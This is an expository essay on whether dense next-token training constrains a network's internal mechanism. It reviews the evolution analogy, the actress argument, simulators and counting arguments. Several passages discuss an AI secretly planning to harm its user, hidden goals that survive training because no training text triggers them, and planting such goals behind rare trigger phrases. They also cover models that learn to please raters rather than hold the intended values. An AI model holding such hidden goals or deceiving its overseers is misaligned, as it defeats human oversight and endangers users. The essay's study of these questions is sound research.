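# Whether Dense Supervision of Outputs Constrains the Internal Cognition a Trained Network Learns

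## What training on every token specifies

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which is divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the main phase of training, the network receives an error signal for every token. Training with a signal for every output is called dense supervision. Sparse supervision gives one signal for a long run of outputs, such as a win or loss at the end of a chess game. AI safety researchers disagree about how much dense supervision determines what a network learns, and they often compare it with natural selection, which corrects a genome far less often. Dense supervision clearly makes a model good at predicting text like its training text, but it is much less clear whether it also determines how the network makes its predictions, and whether a network that predicts what people write could contain goals of its own.

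### From text to a loss

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a form that remains basic, in which units sit in layers. Each unit multiplies the values of the units below it by numbers on the connections, called weights, then adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training changes the weights, but they stay the same from one input to the next. The network's internal activity is the set of values its units take for a particular input. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output.

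Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text but not from later ones. The model uses the same weights at every position. It then computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary cut down to four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

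The loss measures how badly the predictions fit the text. For a text of tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, it is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}),

where p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. Here is the sum for "The cat sat down", with one token per word, invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| True preceding text | Next token | Probability | −log p |
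|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The | cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The cat | sat | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The cat sat | down | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The total loss is 8.52, or 2.13 per token. This is the negative logarithm of 0.0002, the product of the four probabilities, so lowering the loss means raising the probability of the whole sentence. Doubling the probability of "cat" from 0.02 to 0.04 would reduce the loss by 0.69. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the right answers, which is why Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, counts next-token prediction as ordinary supervised learning.

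The left-hand column of the table always holds the true text. Even if the model gives "slept" a higher probability than "sat" after "The cat", training moves on to the next position with "The cat sat". This practice is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). When people use the finished model, it draws a token from its own probabilities, adds it to the text and continues from there. Pretraining therefore never corrects the model on a passage it has written itself.

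### How the error reaches the weights

Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The smallest network with a hidden layer has an input x, one hidden unit h = w₁x, and an output y = w₂h. Suppose w₁ starts at 2, w₂ starts at 3, the input is 1, and the desired output d is 12. The forward pass gives h = 2 and y = 6, which is too low. Rumelhart and colleagues measured error as half the squared difference, ½(y − d)². The chain rule gives the derivative of this error as (y − d)·h = −12 for w₂ and (y − d)·w₂·x = −18 for w₁. Training then moves each weight a small step against its derivative. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ becomes 2.18 and w₂ becomes 3.12, which raises the output to about 6.8.

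A language model is trained by the same procedure, with far more weights. The backward pass starts from the scores at the output. The derivative of the next-token loss with respect to each score is that token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the one that came next. If "all" is the true continuation in the textbook's example, the derivatives for the four scores are −0.56, +0.33, +0.15 and +0.08. A single token of text therefore corrects the model's estimate for every entry in the vocabulary.

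This calculation has no target for h, which matters only as a step in computing y. Once the product of the two weights is 12, both derivatives are zero, whether the weights are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. Rumelhart and colleagues introduced hidden units as units whose desired states "are not specified by the task". Training constantly changes the internals, but the loss depends on them only through the outputs.

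That can still be enough to give the internals a recognisable structure. In the same paper, a small network learned facts about two matching family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship, it had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the remaining four right. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. This was one trained network, and different starting weights might not have produced the same units.

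In a transformer, the error at one token also affects how the network processes other tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the correction for each position into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from predicting later tokens, when those predictions draw on the position through attention. The shared part comes from predictions that do not use the position's activity but change the weights that all positions share.

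Because of the pre-cached and shared parts, a network can learn to encode information that is useless for predicting the next token. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from random Othello games and examined how it encoded the squares that made no difference to the next legal move. The direct influence on the encoding of those squares was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), while the shared influence (2.93 to 9.91) and the pre-cached influence (0.55 to 3.05) were both positive. The network did encode those squares, though less reliably than the ones that mattered.

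It is less clear how much pre-caching contributes in ordinary language. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models with the backward path between positions blocked. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task. On language, they found more evidence for what they call breadcrumbs, where features that help with the present token happen to help with later ones too, although pre-caching increased with model size. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the same path in tiny models trained on children's stories, the loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 with the path open. This large difference suggests that even a very small model makes some use of the path.

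### Outputs on the training distribution, outputs elsewhere, and the mechanism

Supervising a network's outputs might fix three different things: its outputs on the training distribution (the range of inputs it trains on and their frequencies), its outputs on inputs outside that distribution, and its mechanism, the internal computation that turns an input into an output. Showing that supervision fixes the first does not show that it fixes the other two, and a toy language is enough to illustrate the difference.

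Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so it has probability zero in training and the loss has no term for it. A model could still add two b's to make the numbers equal, or do anything else, without changing its loss.

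The experiment supported this. Ordinarily trained models kept the numbers equal in 43.7% of the completions of such rule-breaking prompts, averaged over 20 seeds (a seed is the random starting weights and data order of a training run). Two other kinds of model were trained with an extra term, which rewarded keeping the numbers equal in one and discouraged it in the other. All three kinds reached the same minimal loss on held-out strings but differed widely on the rule-breaking prompts. Statisticians would call the behaviour on those prompts non-identifiable, because the data do not determine it. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) adds that most identifiability theory assumes test data drawn from the training distribution, which poorly fits how language models are actually used.

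Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every possible input. For example, two programs that check whether a string belongs to the toy language can agree on every string but use different procedures. One confirms that no a follows a b, then compares the number of a's with the number of b's. The other repeatedly removes an a from the front and a b from the back until nothing remains or a removal fails.

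*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this in real networks. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows its output for every input. One network, found by an open-ended evolutionary search, produced an image of a skull. The researchers then trained another by conventional gradient descent to produce the same image. The evolved network was fairly modular inside. In the trained one, information about a single feature was split into disconnected pieces, and features that should have been independent were entangled. This shows that networks with identical outputs can have different internal mechanisms. It is weaker evidence about how far two ordinary training runs would differ, because these two networks came from very different search procedures.

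### Density and coverage

Density is the number of signals per text, and coverage is the variety of the texts. The two are easy to confuse because the corpora used to train large models have plenty of both. Dolma, an open corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe, holds three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books, encyclopaedias and social media. But a corpus of one sentence copied a million times would have full density and almost no coverage. In the toy language, another billion strings of a's and b's would add billions of signals, but none of them would come after "abaa".

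In practice, the average loss barely constrains a model's outputs on rare prompts, even if real text is messy enough to give almost any prompt some small probability. Reizinger and colleagues accept that a model's outputs become identifiable in principle once every sequence has a probability above zero. But suppose that one token in a billion follows a certain kind of prompt, and that one model gives that token a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.001. The models' average losses per token then differ by about seven billionths, far too little to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified setting, for any model with this ability, they can construct another that lacks it but whose predictions are, on average, as close as one likes to those of the first.

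Kumar and colleagues argue that a network's internal mechanism also starts to matter for its behaviour where training examples are sparse. There the network has to interpolate or extrapolate, and its output depends on whether the general principles it learned elsewhere still apply. They offer this as a hypothesis about large models, but their demonstrations use networks that draw pictures.

The density of supervision also affects a network's internal representations. Because the loss applies to whole tokens, token size determines how finely the supervision is divided. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578. Some models gave the answer as a single token, with one loss for the whole number and no credit for individual correct digits. Others gave it as three tokens, units first,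 each with its own loss. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the answer's digits from internal activity at the equals sign. In the three-token models, the probes could read only the units digit, and their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance at every layer. In the single-token models, they could read all three digits by the last layer. Splitting up the input numbers made no comparable difference.

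The denser signal therefore produced a different mechanism, which computed less in a single forward pass. It also made the task easier. The selected networks with digit-by-digit numbers throughout got every test sum right, while those with whole-number tokens throughout got 85% right. Baeumel and colleagues chose the units-first order so that no digit would depend on a later one, which removes any reason to work ahead. The Othello result suggests that networks do encode more than the next token requires when the extra information is useful for later predictions.

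### What chooses among solutions that fit equally well

If many networks fit the training text equally well, the one that training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others with the same fit. The idea predates deep learning. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces it to Mitchell, who defined bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another apart from strict consistency with the training examples, and argued that consistency alone could never be enough to choose one.

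Three points on a straight line do not determine the curve that passes through them. The curve y = x passes through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any value of c. At x = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 3 + 6c, which can be any number. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials to explain what he calls a soft inductive bias. A method can allow very complicated curves but penalize higher powers of x more than lower ones. Given points on a line, it produces the line, because the line fits them perfectly with the smallest penalty.

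In Wilson's example the loss includes the preference explicitly, but in deep learning the preference is often an implicit by-product of the training procedure. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that stochastic gradient descent on linear models leads to solutions with small weights, even though no one specified that preference. The two-weight network above also has an implicit bias. If the steps are very small, training that starts from weights of 2 and 3 ends near 3.12 and 3.84, and training that starts from 1 and 5 ends near 2.23 and 5.38. Both final pairs multiply to 12, so they have the same loss, and the starting point determines which pair training reaches.

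Language models show the effect at a larger scale. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they transfer to other tasks, and that the better ones tended to be in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights alter the loss less. The 43.7% success rate in the toy language has a similar origin. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, because the loss did not depend on how the model completed those prompts. Inferring a network's mechanism from its low loss also requires an assumption about inductive bias, which dense supervision alone does not supply.

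### Training after pretraining

Current models first learn to predict a large corpus, a stage called pretraining. They then go through fine-tuning, which continues training on new and usually much narrower data. Jurafsky and Martin describe the common form, instruction tuning, in which the data are questions and commands paired with good responses. Fine-tuning still uses the next-token loss, so the supervision remains dense, but it covers a smaller range of text.

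Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which a system learns to choose actions that maximise a reward over time. For a language model, the action is typically an answer the model writes, and the reward may be a single score for the whole answer, based on people's preferences between answers or on a check of the result. Rothschild points out that such a signal conveys little in chess because it doesn't indicate which moves were good. Teacher forcing also no longer applies, because the model generates each token from its own earlier tokens.

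## The arguments over whether matching outputs shapes the thinking behind them

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection gives an even sparser signal than one score for a whole answer. A genome gets roughly one result per lifetime, the number of descendants its carrier leaves. Selection nevertheless produced humans, few of whom care about spreading their genes as such. They use birth control, and they enjoy ice cream, which their ancestors never encountered. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading proponents of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, treat this history as a warning that a process can select for one thing over a very long time and still produce minds that want something else. They see gradient descent as another such process.

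Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this comparison matches the wrong things. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains but its good behaviour does not.) Evolution works on two levels: selection changes the genome, and the brain that the genome specifies does nearly all the learning. At two updates per second over a 20-year generation, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Death then erases what the brain has learned, except what culture passes on.

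Gradient descent changes the same weights that produce the output, with no separate learner in between. Pope writes that to copy evolution's arrangement, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose loss did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares people who draw lessons from evolution to carmakers who study a rival whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps.

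The birth control example also changes on this account. Nobody alive today trained in the ancestral environment, and each brain learns afresh from its own rewards and sensory errors. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of one system on different data, whereas people usually describe a system that trained in one environment and then misbehaved in another.

Pope argues about levels and says little about how often the signal arrives. A reader who reviewed Pope's essay noted that gradient descent gives current AI systems far more feedback than evolution gave the human reward system, but admitted to going back and forth on whether this matters. Three hundred thousand years of human existence contain about 15,000 generations of 20 years, while a corpus like Dolma supplies three trillion next-token errors. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference,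 because selection acts on many individuals at once and training averages the errors on many tokens before each change to the weights. They also measure the density of feedback but not its coverage, and more corrections do not by themselves rule out unwanted motives that do not affect the corrected outputs.

Some replies to the evolution comparison concede part of it. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, accepts that both evolution and neural network training can instil values that are useful for a while and later turn out to be misaligned. But it argues that their mechanisms differ and so limit the possible bad values in different ways. For example, genes worked through explicit reward circuits in the brain for technical reasons that, the essay argues, do not apply to neural networks.

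A defender of the comparison can also use Pope's account of birth control against him. If people's values come from the details of their learning rather than from the criterion that selected their genes, then a network's values will come from the details of its data and training procedure, and may still differ from what the developers intended.

Long chains of reasoning complicate the contrast further. Many models now reason at length in writing before they answer, and one reader asked whether this was the kind of fast inner process that Pope had ruled out. Another reader replied that training can correct the written reasoning, whereas selection cannot write an organism's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its weights from one chain to the next, so it does not start from scratch as a newborn does. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) makes the separate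 point that human feedback may become less dense once AIs make top-level plans as well as individual, second-by-second actions.

### The actress argument

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky makes another argument, which does not depend on evolution. He considers what a language model such as OpenAI's GPT must be able to do to minimize its next-token loss. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring, which is far harder. A good enough predictor would also foresee which mistakes a particular writer was going to make, and if it later played that writer, it could reproduce those mistakes without being prone to them itself.

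Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book, develop the idea with an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. As a set of premises, the combined argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining scores a model on its predictions of text by a huge number of different people.
2. Predicting a person's words can take abilities that the person lacks, such as foreseeing that person's errors.
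3. Predicting all these people is therefore a different and harder task than being any one of them.
4. A predictor that shared the state of the person it was predicting would do worse. A drunk actress would think sloppily and might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol.
5. Training works against anything that makes predictions worse, so even someone who constantly adjusted the actress's brain to improve her predictions would not make her drunk.
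6. People often predict each other by putting themselves in the other's place, but this works because they share a brain design, and an untrained network has nothing in common with a human brain.
7. So, without some further argument, nobody should expect a network that predicts or plays people to resemble them inside.

Only the claim about constant adjustment concerns dense supervision. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that training affects the internals, and argue that it works against drunkenness because drunkenness reduces accuracy. More frequent corrections would only make the actress better at her job. They say "probably not" and explicitly don't rule out machines with states that resemble human ones. They are firmer about kindness. They write that an AI trained only on all the kind things people have ever said might make them cry, but "it wouldn't be real".

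Drunkenness is a convenient example because it impairs almost everything a person does, but most traits do not. Someone who loves dogs can predict what a cat lover will say, and a kind predictor would not obviously be worse than an indifferent one at predicting cruel people. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that kindness would raise the loss, or at least that training would not tend to produce it.

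The conclusion that the network probably does not resemble its characters also does not imply that it has aims of its own. The actress has a life outside the theatre because she was a person before anyone hired her. A network begins with random weights, so whatever it has apart from its characters must also come from training.

### Whether a harder task means different thinking

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that learning from human text does not limit a model to human ability, but he objects to inferring that a harder task leads to different thinking. Brains also work partly by predicting their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either, since perfectly predicting what a physicist will see at a particle collider would require knowing how particles behave. If nobody can order the two tasks by difficulty, the difficulty of one cannot show that it needs an alien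 kind of thought. Kulveit develops the comparison in *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023) through active inference, a theory that brains both predict their input and act to bring it about. The paper concludes that language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results.

Kulveit adds that we can infer little about what a system will learn from what a loss would reward in principle. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but speculating about minds that would succeed would teach us almost nothing about those people. Brains and networks both have limited resources and must use them where they reduce error most. Predicting random mistakes is rarely worth the effort, but the most efficient way to predict systematic ones is often to run the process that produces them.

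Suppose a pupil never carries when adding, and so writes 27 + 15 = 32 and 48 + 36 = 74. A network predicting the pupil's answers could memorise each one, but adding without carrying takes far fewer resources. If the network learned to do that, it would share the pupil's mechanism for this task, although it could still add correctly when predicting someone else. Limited resources can therefore lead a predictor towards human ways of thinking, though Kulveit accepts that in other cases they can lead it away.

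Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve the model's task, and that he was arguing against the belief that a model trained on human text must stop at human ability. Kulveit accepts that point but still rejects the argument for it. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay similarly objected that the title calls the models predictors, while the argument shows only that they are trained to predict. The reviewer also asked why the task's difficulty should matter, since a different task would seem to be enough to conclude that the thinking is different.

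The premise that a predictor must sometimes outdo the people it predicts still holds after this exchange. But inferring from it that the predictor uses an inhuman mechanism requires at least some account of which mechanisms networks learn easily, which is a question about inductive bias.

### Whether gradient descent would dismantle a secret plan

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope also start from the idea that training discourages whatever does not improve performance, but reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023) puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In it, they consider an AI that is secretly planning to kill its user. They say that gradient descent will "notice" the plan and make it less likely in future, because the circuitry behind it "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance" (quoted in Byrnes,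 2023, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*).

"Notice" is a loose word here, since gradient descent works from derivatives and has no access to plans as such. The claim therefore depends on whether those derivatives would change the circuitry in question. A small calculation like the one for the two-weight network shows when they would.

Suppose a hidden unit that belongs to such a plan has a value of 2 on ordinary training text, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it doesn't affect the output yet. If the output is 6 and the target is 12, the derivative for the outgoing weight is (6 − 12)·2 = −12, and a step size of 0.01 raises the weight to 0.12. From then on, the error also affects the weights that feed the unit, and training begins to reshape the unit for prediction. If the unit instead stays off until its input passes a threshold that no training text reaches, its value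 is 0 on all of that text. The derivatives for its outgoing weight and for the weights that feed it are then always 0, so training changes none of them.

So the claim is plausible for planning that runs throughout training and takes up units that could be reducing the loss. It is much weaker for machinery that activates only on inputs outside the training distribution. Weights in a real network usually serve several purposes, so training on other things may damage dormant machinery by accident, though less reliably than direct pressure would. The claim fails for a plan that improves performance, because the training signal would reward an AI for seeking high scores now in order to do something else later.

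Steven Byrnes, who studies possible AI designs modelled on the brain, offers a human counter-example. A person can keep a secret desire for years without ever acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it, even after millions of other thoughts. He tentatively suggests that this is because the brain edits desires mainly through temporal-difference learning, which adjusts predictions of future reward when later predictions or rewards disagree with them. He considers this method much cruder than gradient descent.

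That explanation limits what the counter-example shows. Byrnes applies it to a future brain-like AI and says he has no settled view about systems trained like today's language models, for which he finds both optimistic and pessimistic accounts plausible. Belrose, in reply, asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire. She maintained that her and Pope's arguments apply to any AI whose developers use a white-box optimiser, a method that directly updates the network's internals. Her question is fair, since a secret desire may carry no penalty by the brain's own standards. The human case shows that learning can continue for years without removing a hidden aim, but it is weak evidence about an aim that uses up resources under gradient descent.

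Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, partly agreed with both sides in a comment on Byrnes's post. He thinks gradient-based training probably does make it harder for a network to retain thinking that doesn't directly help in training. But in his example, human raters reward a model by pressing a thumbs-up button, and throughout training they press it exactly when they are happy. Marks thinks it is unclear whether the model would come to value happy humans or pressed buttons. Both values would produce the same outputs in training, so neither would involve idle circuitry that gradient descent could repurpose.

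### Modular arithmetic, goodness and counting

The actress argument seems to imply false conclusions if it applies to every kind of prediction. Davis (2024) raises this objection in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Simplicia asks why, if a network can predict barroom talk without getting drunk, it can't also predict the answers to modular arithmetic without doing modular arithmetic. Modular arithmetic is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 6 gives 3. But small networks that learn it from examples do compute the sums, and researchers have worked out how.

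Doomimir replies that predicting drunks differs from doing arithmetic. The actress needs to know everything the drunks know in addition to what she knows herself, but being drunk would get in her way. Arithmetic has nothing similar to leave out, because the task consists entirely of the knowledge. The distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it Doomimir concedes that matching outputs sometimes determines a good deal about the computation. They still have to settle whether a given trait is more like drunkenness or more like knowledge of arithmetic.

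Doomimir is sure that the success with arithmetic will not extend to "goodness". He says messy tasks have no unique solution, so a network that appears to have learned such a task will behave strangely on inputs that it treats as ordinary but people do not. Simplicia answers that "text" and "images" are also messy, and networks have learned those well enough to write English and produce commissioned art. She does not think it matters whether the network is good inside, as long as it keeps computing good behaviour.

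Anyone can check the answer to a sum, even one outside the training data, which is an advantage of arithmetic that neither Doomimir nor Simplicia dwells on. For goodness, the training data consist of people's judgements. Doomimir points out that human raters will sometimes approve of actions that only look good to them, and that training would then favour a model of the raters over the values the developers intended. Simplicia mentions networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits when only one label in 21 was reliably correct, as long as the right label was still slightly more common than any wrong one. That result concerns errors spread across different wrong labels, but if raters consistently prefer the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the most common label.

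Simplicia attributes the pessimistic view to a counting argument. The argument is that powerful AI systems will pursue goals, and almost none of the astronomically many possible goals are friendly to humans, so training will almost certainly produce an unfriendly system. She replies that the same reasoning would imply that networks can never generalise. On a 12-hour clock, there are 144 pairs of numbers to add. If a network trains on 100 of them, each of the other 44 could have any of 12 answers, which leaves 12⁴⁴, or about 3 × 10⁴⁷, ways to complete the table. Only one is right. If each were equally likely, a network would almost certainly never find it, yet networks trained on part of such a table do learn the rule.

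Counting fails here because training does not choose at random among the solutions that fit. This removes the argument's claim to near-certainty but does not establish the opposite, because an inductive bias that favours simple rules for clock arithmetic may or may not favour friendly goals. In a more specific version of the argument, many goals could lead an AI to behave well in training if it worked out that good behaviour served them, while only a few goals amount to wanting to behave well for its own sake. However, working out that connection takes extra computation each time, and training may favour shorter routes to the same output. Both versions depend on facts about inductive bias that counting cannot supply.

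### Simulators and levels of optimisation

In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus instead compared a language model to the laws of physics. Physical laws have no goals, but they determine how a situation develops, whether it contains a person with plans or a pile of rocks. A model likewise determines how a text continues. The text may contain people with incompatible aims, or no people at all, and janus calls these contents simulacra. Yudkowsky ends his essay by denying that GPTs are simulators. janus replied that a predictor becomes a simulator as soon as someone samples from it in a loop.

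On the simulator view, a trained network is like a law of physics and has nothing corresponding to the wishes an actress still has after the play ends. A more capable model would only be better at continuing texts. The view is attractive partly because it posits nothing beyond what the loss rewards. Its weakness, which the actress argument shares, is that it rests on an inference from the training task to what the trained network is.

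Like Kulveit's comparison with the brain, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* matches terms from the simulator view to terms from predictive processing, the family of theories on which brains learn by predicting their input. The next token corresponds to sensory input, and the pressure to work out what produced the training text corresponds to a brain's learning a model of the world. If the comparison holds, a predictor can have goals, since people are predictors of this kind and have goals. But people also have reward circuitry, which pretraining does not provide.

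Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, distinguishes the processes that shape a mind at different levels. Evolution shaped the genome, which provides learning algorithms. According to the theory of predictive coding, the most powerful of these adjusts the brain to predict its next sensory input. That learning builds a model of the world, which ordinary thoughts use. In an AI, the company takes the place of evolution and next-token prediction takes the place of predictive coding.

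Alexander argues that the criterion that shaped a system need not appear in its thoughts. Selection for reproduction shaped the brain, but a person solving a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to take a vow of celibacy. Nor does the person experience solving the problem as predicting sense data. By the same reasoning, a network shaped by next-token prediction need not contain anything like deliberation about which token comes next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that their model Claude calculates where to break a line geometrically, using curves in six dimensions.

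Alexander is arguing against the claim that AIs are "just" next-token predictors and therefore do not really think. His argument also counts against inferring a network's mechanism from its loss, whether the inferred mechanism is an actress or a simulator, but it leaves open what the lower levels will contain. His analogy also differs from the evolution comparison made by Yudkowsky and Soares. They compare gradient descent to natural selection, while Alexander compares the AI company to natural selection and gradient descent to learning in the brain. Pope's argument favours Alexander's version, and much of the birth control example's persuasiveness depends on which version a reader accepts.

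### Goals of a character and goals of a network

The claim that a model has goals can mean that the network computes a character with a goal or that the network itself has one, and participants in these debates often move between the two meanings. A novel in which a clerk is hiding a debt from his wife illustrates the first. To predict the clerk's lines well, a network has to encode in some way that he wants to hide the debt, and the loss on those lines penalises a network that does not. His aim affects the output when he speaks or acts, but not when the next document is a soup recipe.

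A network with a goal apart from its characters would keep that goal while writing about the clerk, his wife and the soup, and the goal would influence what it wrote in all three cases, or at least in some when the opportunity arose. Dense supervision directly rewards computing the clerk's aims, since they show up in the text, but it doesn't reward a goal of the network's own in the same way. Because of teacher forcing, a model in pretraining gains nothing by steering a passage. A private goal that changed the predictions would usually make them worse. If it changed no predictions on the training text, the loss would neither create it nor directly remove it.

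Such a goal would therefore need another source, and Davis has Doomimir propose one. Doomimir argues that any system that does powerful thinking will rely on a general search procedure that it can point at different targets, which requires something like a slot for a goal. The system might then consult a model of a nice person, among other things, as an employee consults beliefs about what the boss wants without those beliefs taking over the employee's brain. Simplicia objects that this assumes an agent who existed before training and is using the network as a tool, whereas "The model is the model." Neither position follows from the next-token loss, since Doomimir's is a hypothesis about what great ability requires and Simplicia's is a description of how current training is set up.

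Reinforcement learning doesn't use teacher forcing, so it can reward steering. Later training also tends to make the network speak as one character, the helpful assistant, almost all the time, which can make that character's goals hard to tell from the network's own. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since a character with harmful aims and access to tools could do damage even if the network had no goals of its own. It matters more for predicting what would happen if the character changed, since only the network's own goals should remain.

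### What each side expects an experiment to find

Simplicia asks whether the actress analogy makes any testable prediction about how models generalise. Doomimir answers that it may not make one that people could safely test. A con man who repays a $5 loan may be hoping for a larger one, and if the network is like the con man, both sides expect it to behave well in a test. Simplicia replies that the mismatches must show up in behaviour under some conditions, and that past failures have made sense given the training data. For example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level instead of collecting the coin, after training on levels where the coin was always at that end. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure.

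Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined model, trained only on kind text, raises the same difficulty. They are confident that its kindness would be a performance, but they do not say what observation would distinguish performed kindness from real kindness. Behaviour on ordinary prompts could not, so the evidence would have to come from the network's internals or from its behaviour in situations unlike its training.

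The arguments lead to different predictions about several experiments that researchers can run. The middle column below follows the arguments of Belrose, Pope and Simplicia, and the right-hand column follows those of Yudkowsky, Soares and Doomimir. Few of them have committed to the predictions in this form.

| Experiment | If training largely settles the internals | If training mainly settles the outputs |
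|---|---|---|
| Train many networks on the same task from different seeds | The same mechanism keeps appearing | Networks with equal loss work in different ways |
| Plant a hidden goal, then continue dense training on ordinary text | The goal fades as its circuitry finds other uses | The goal survives if the text does not trigger it |
| Train a model on good behaviour and test it in unfamiliar situations | Good behaviour carries over, and failures are traceable to the data | Failures appear that nobody named in advance |
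| Compare dense and sparse training that reach equal performance | Dense training leaves fewer unwanted aims | Density makes little difference to the aims |

The simulator view doesn't fit into a single column. If it is right, researchers who look inside a model will find the goals of whichever character is present, and those goals will disappear when the text moves on from that character. If the actress argument is right, they will find machinery for telling speakers apart and working out what each would say, and the model will represent the speakers' states without having them itself. These two findings could be hard to tell apart, because representing a state and simulating it may involve identical activity. A goal that persisted across unrelated characters would be much easier to interpret, and it would count against the simulator view.

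Planting a goal is the closest test of the dismantling claim, but the result would depend on how the researchers planted it. If they taught the model to act on the goal only after a rare trigger phrase, the goal would be dormant on ordinary text, and the derivatives there would provide little or no pressure to remove it. If the goal survived, that would show that dense training can leave a hidden goal in place, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether such a goal would arise on its own.

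## Mathematical results on what outputs determine

Mathematics can settle part of this dispute without any training runs. The two-weight network showed that different weights can give the same output, and a slightly larger network shows how much the hidden layer can change while the output stays the same.

### Different hidden layers with the same outputs

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no nonlinear function. Its hidden layer is h = W₁x and its output is y = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are 2×2 weight matrices. If A is any invertible 2×2 matrix, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x.

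For example, let W₁ have rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), let W₂ have rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and let A have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then AW₁ has rows (2, 2) and (1, 2), and W₂A⁻¹ has rows (3, −3) and (−1, 2).

| Input | Hidden layer, original | Hidden layer, changed | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |

In the original network, each hidden unit responds to only one of the inputs, so a researcher might reasonably describe the units as two detectors. In the changed network, both units respond to both inputs, and the two hidden vectors are only about 18 degrees apart.

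A nonlinear function between the layers rules out most choices of A, but some remain. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives the simplest case, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections. Such changes may not matter much, because A is invertible, so the hidden layer keeps the same information and a linear probe could read it equally well. Researchers therefore usually ask whether a representation is identifiable up to some set of harmless changes, meaning that the outputs determine everything else about it.

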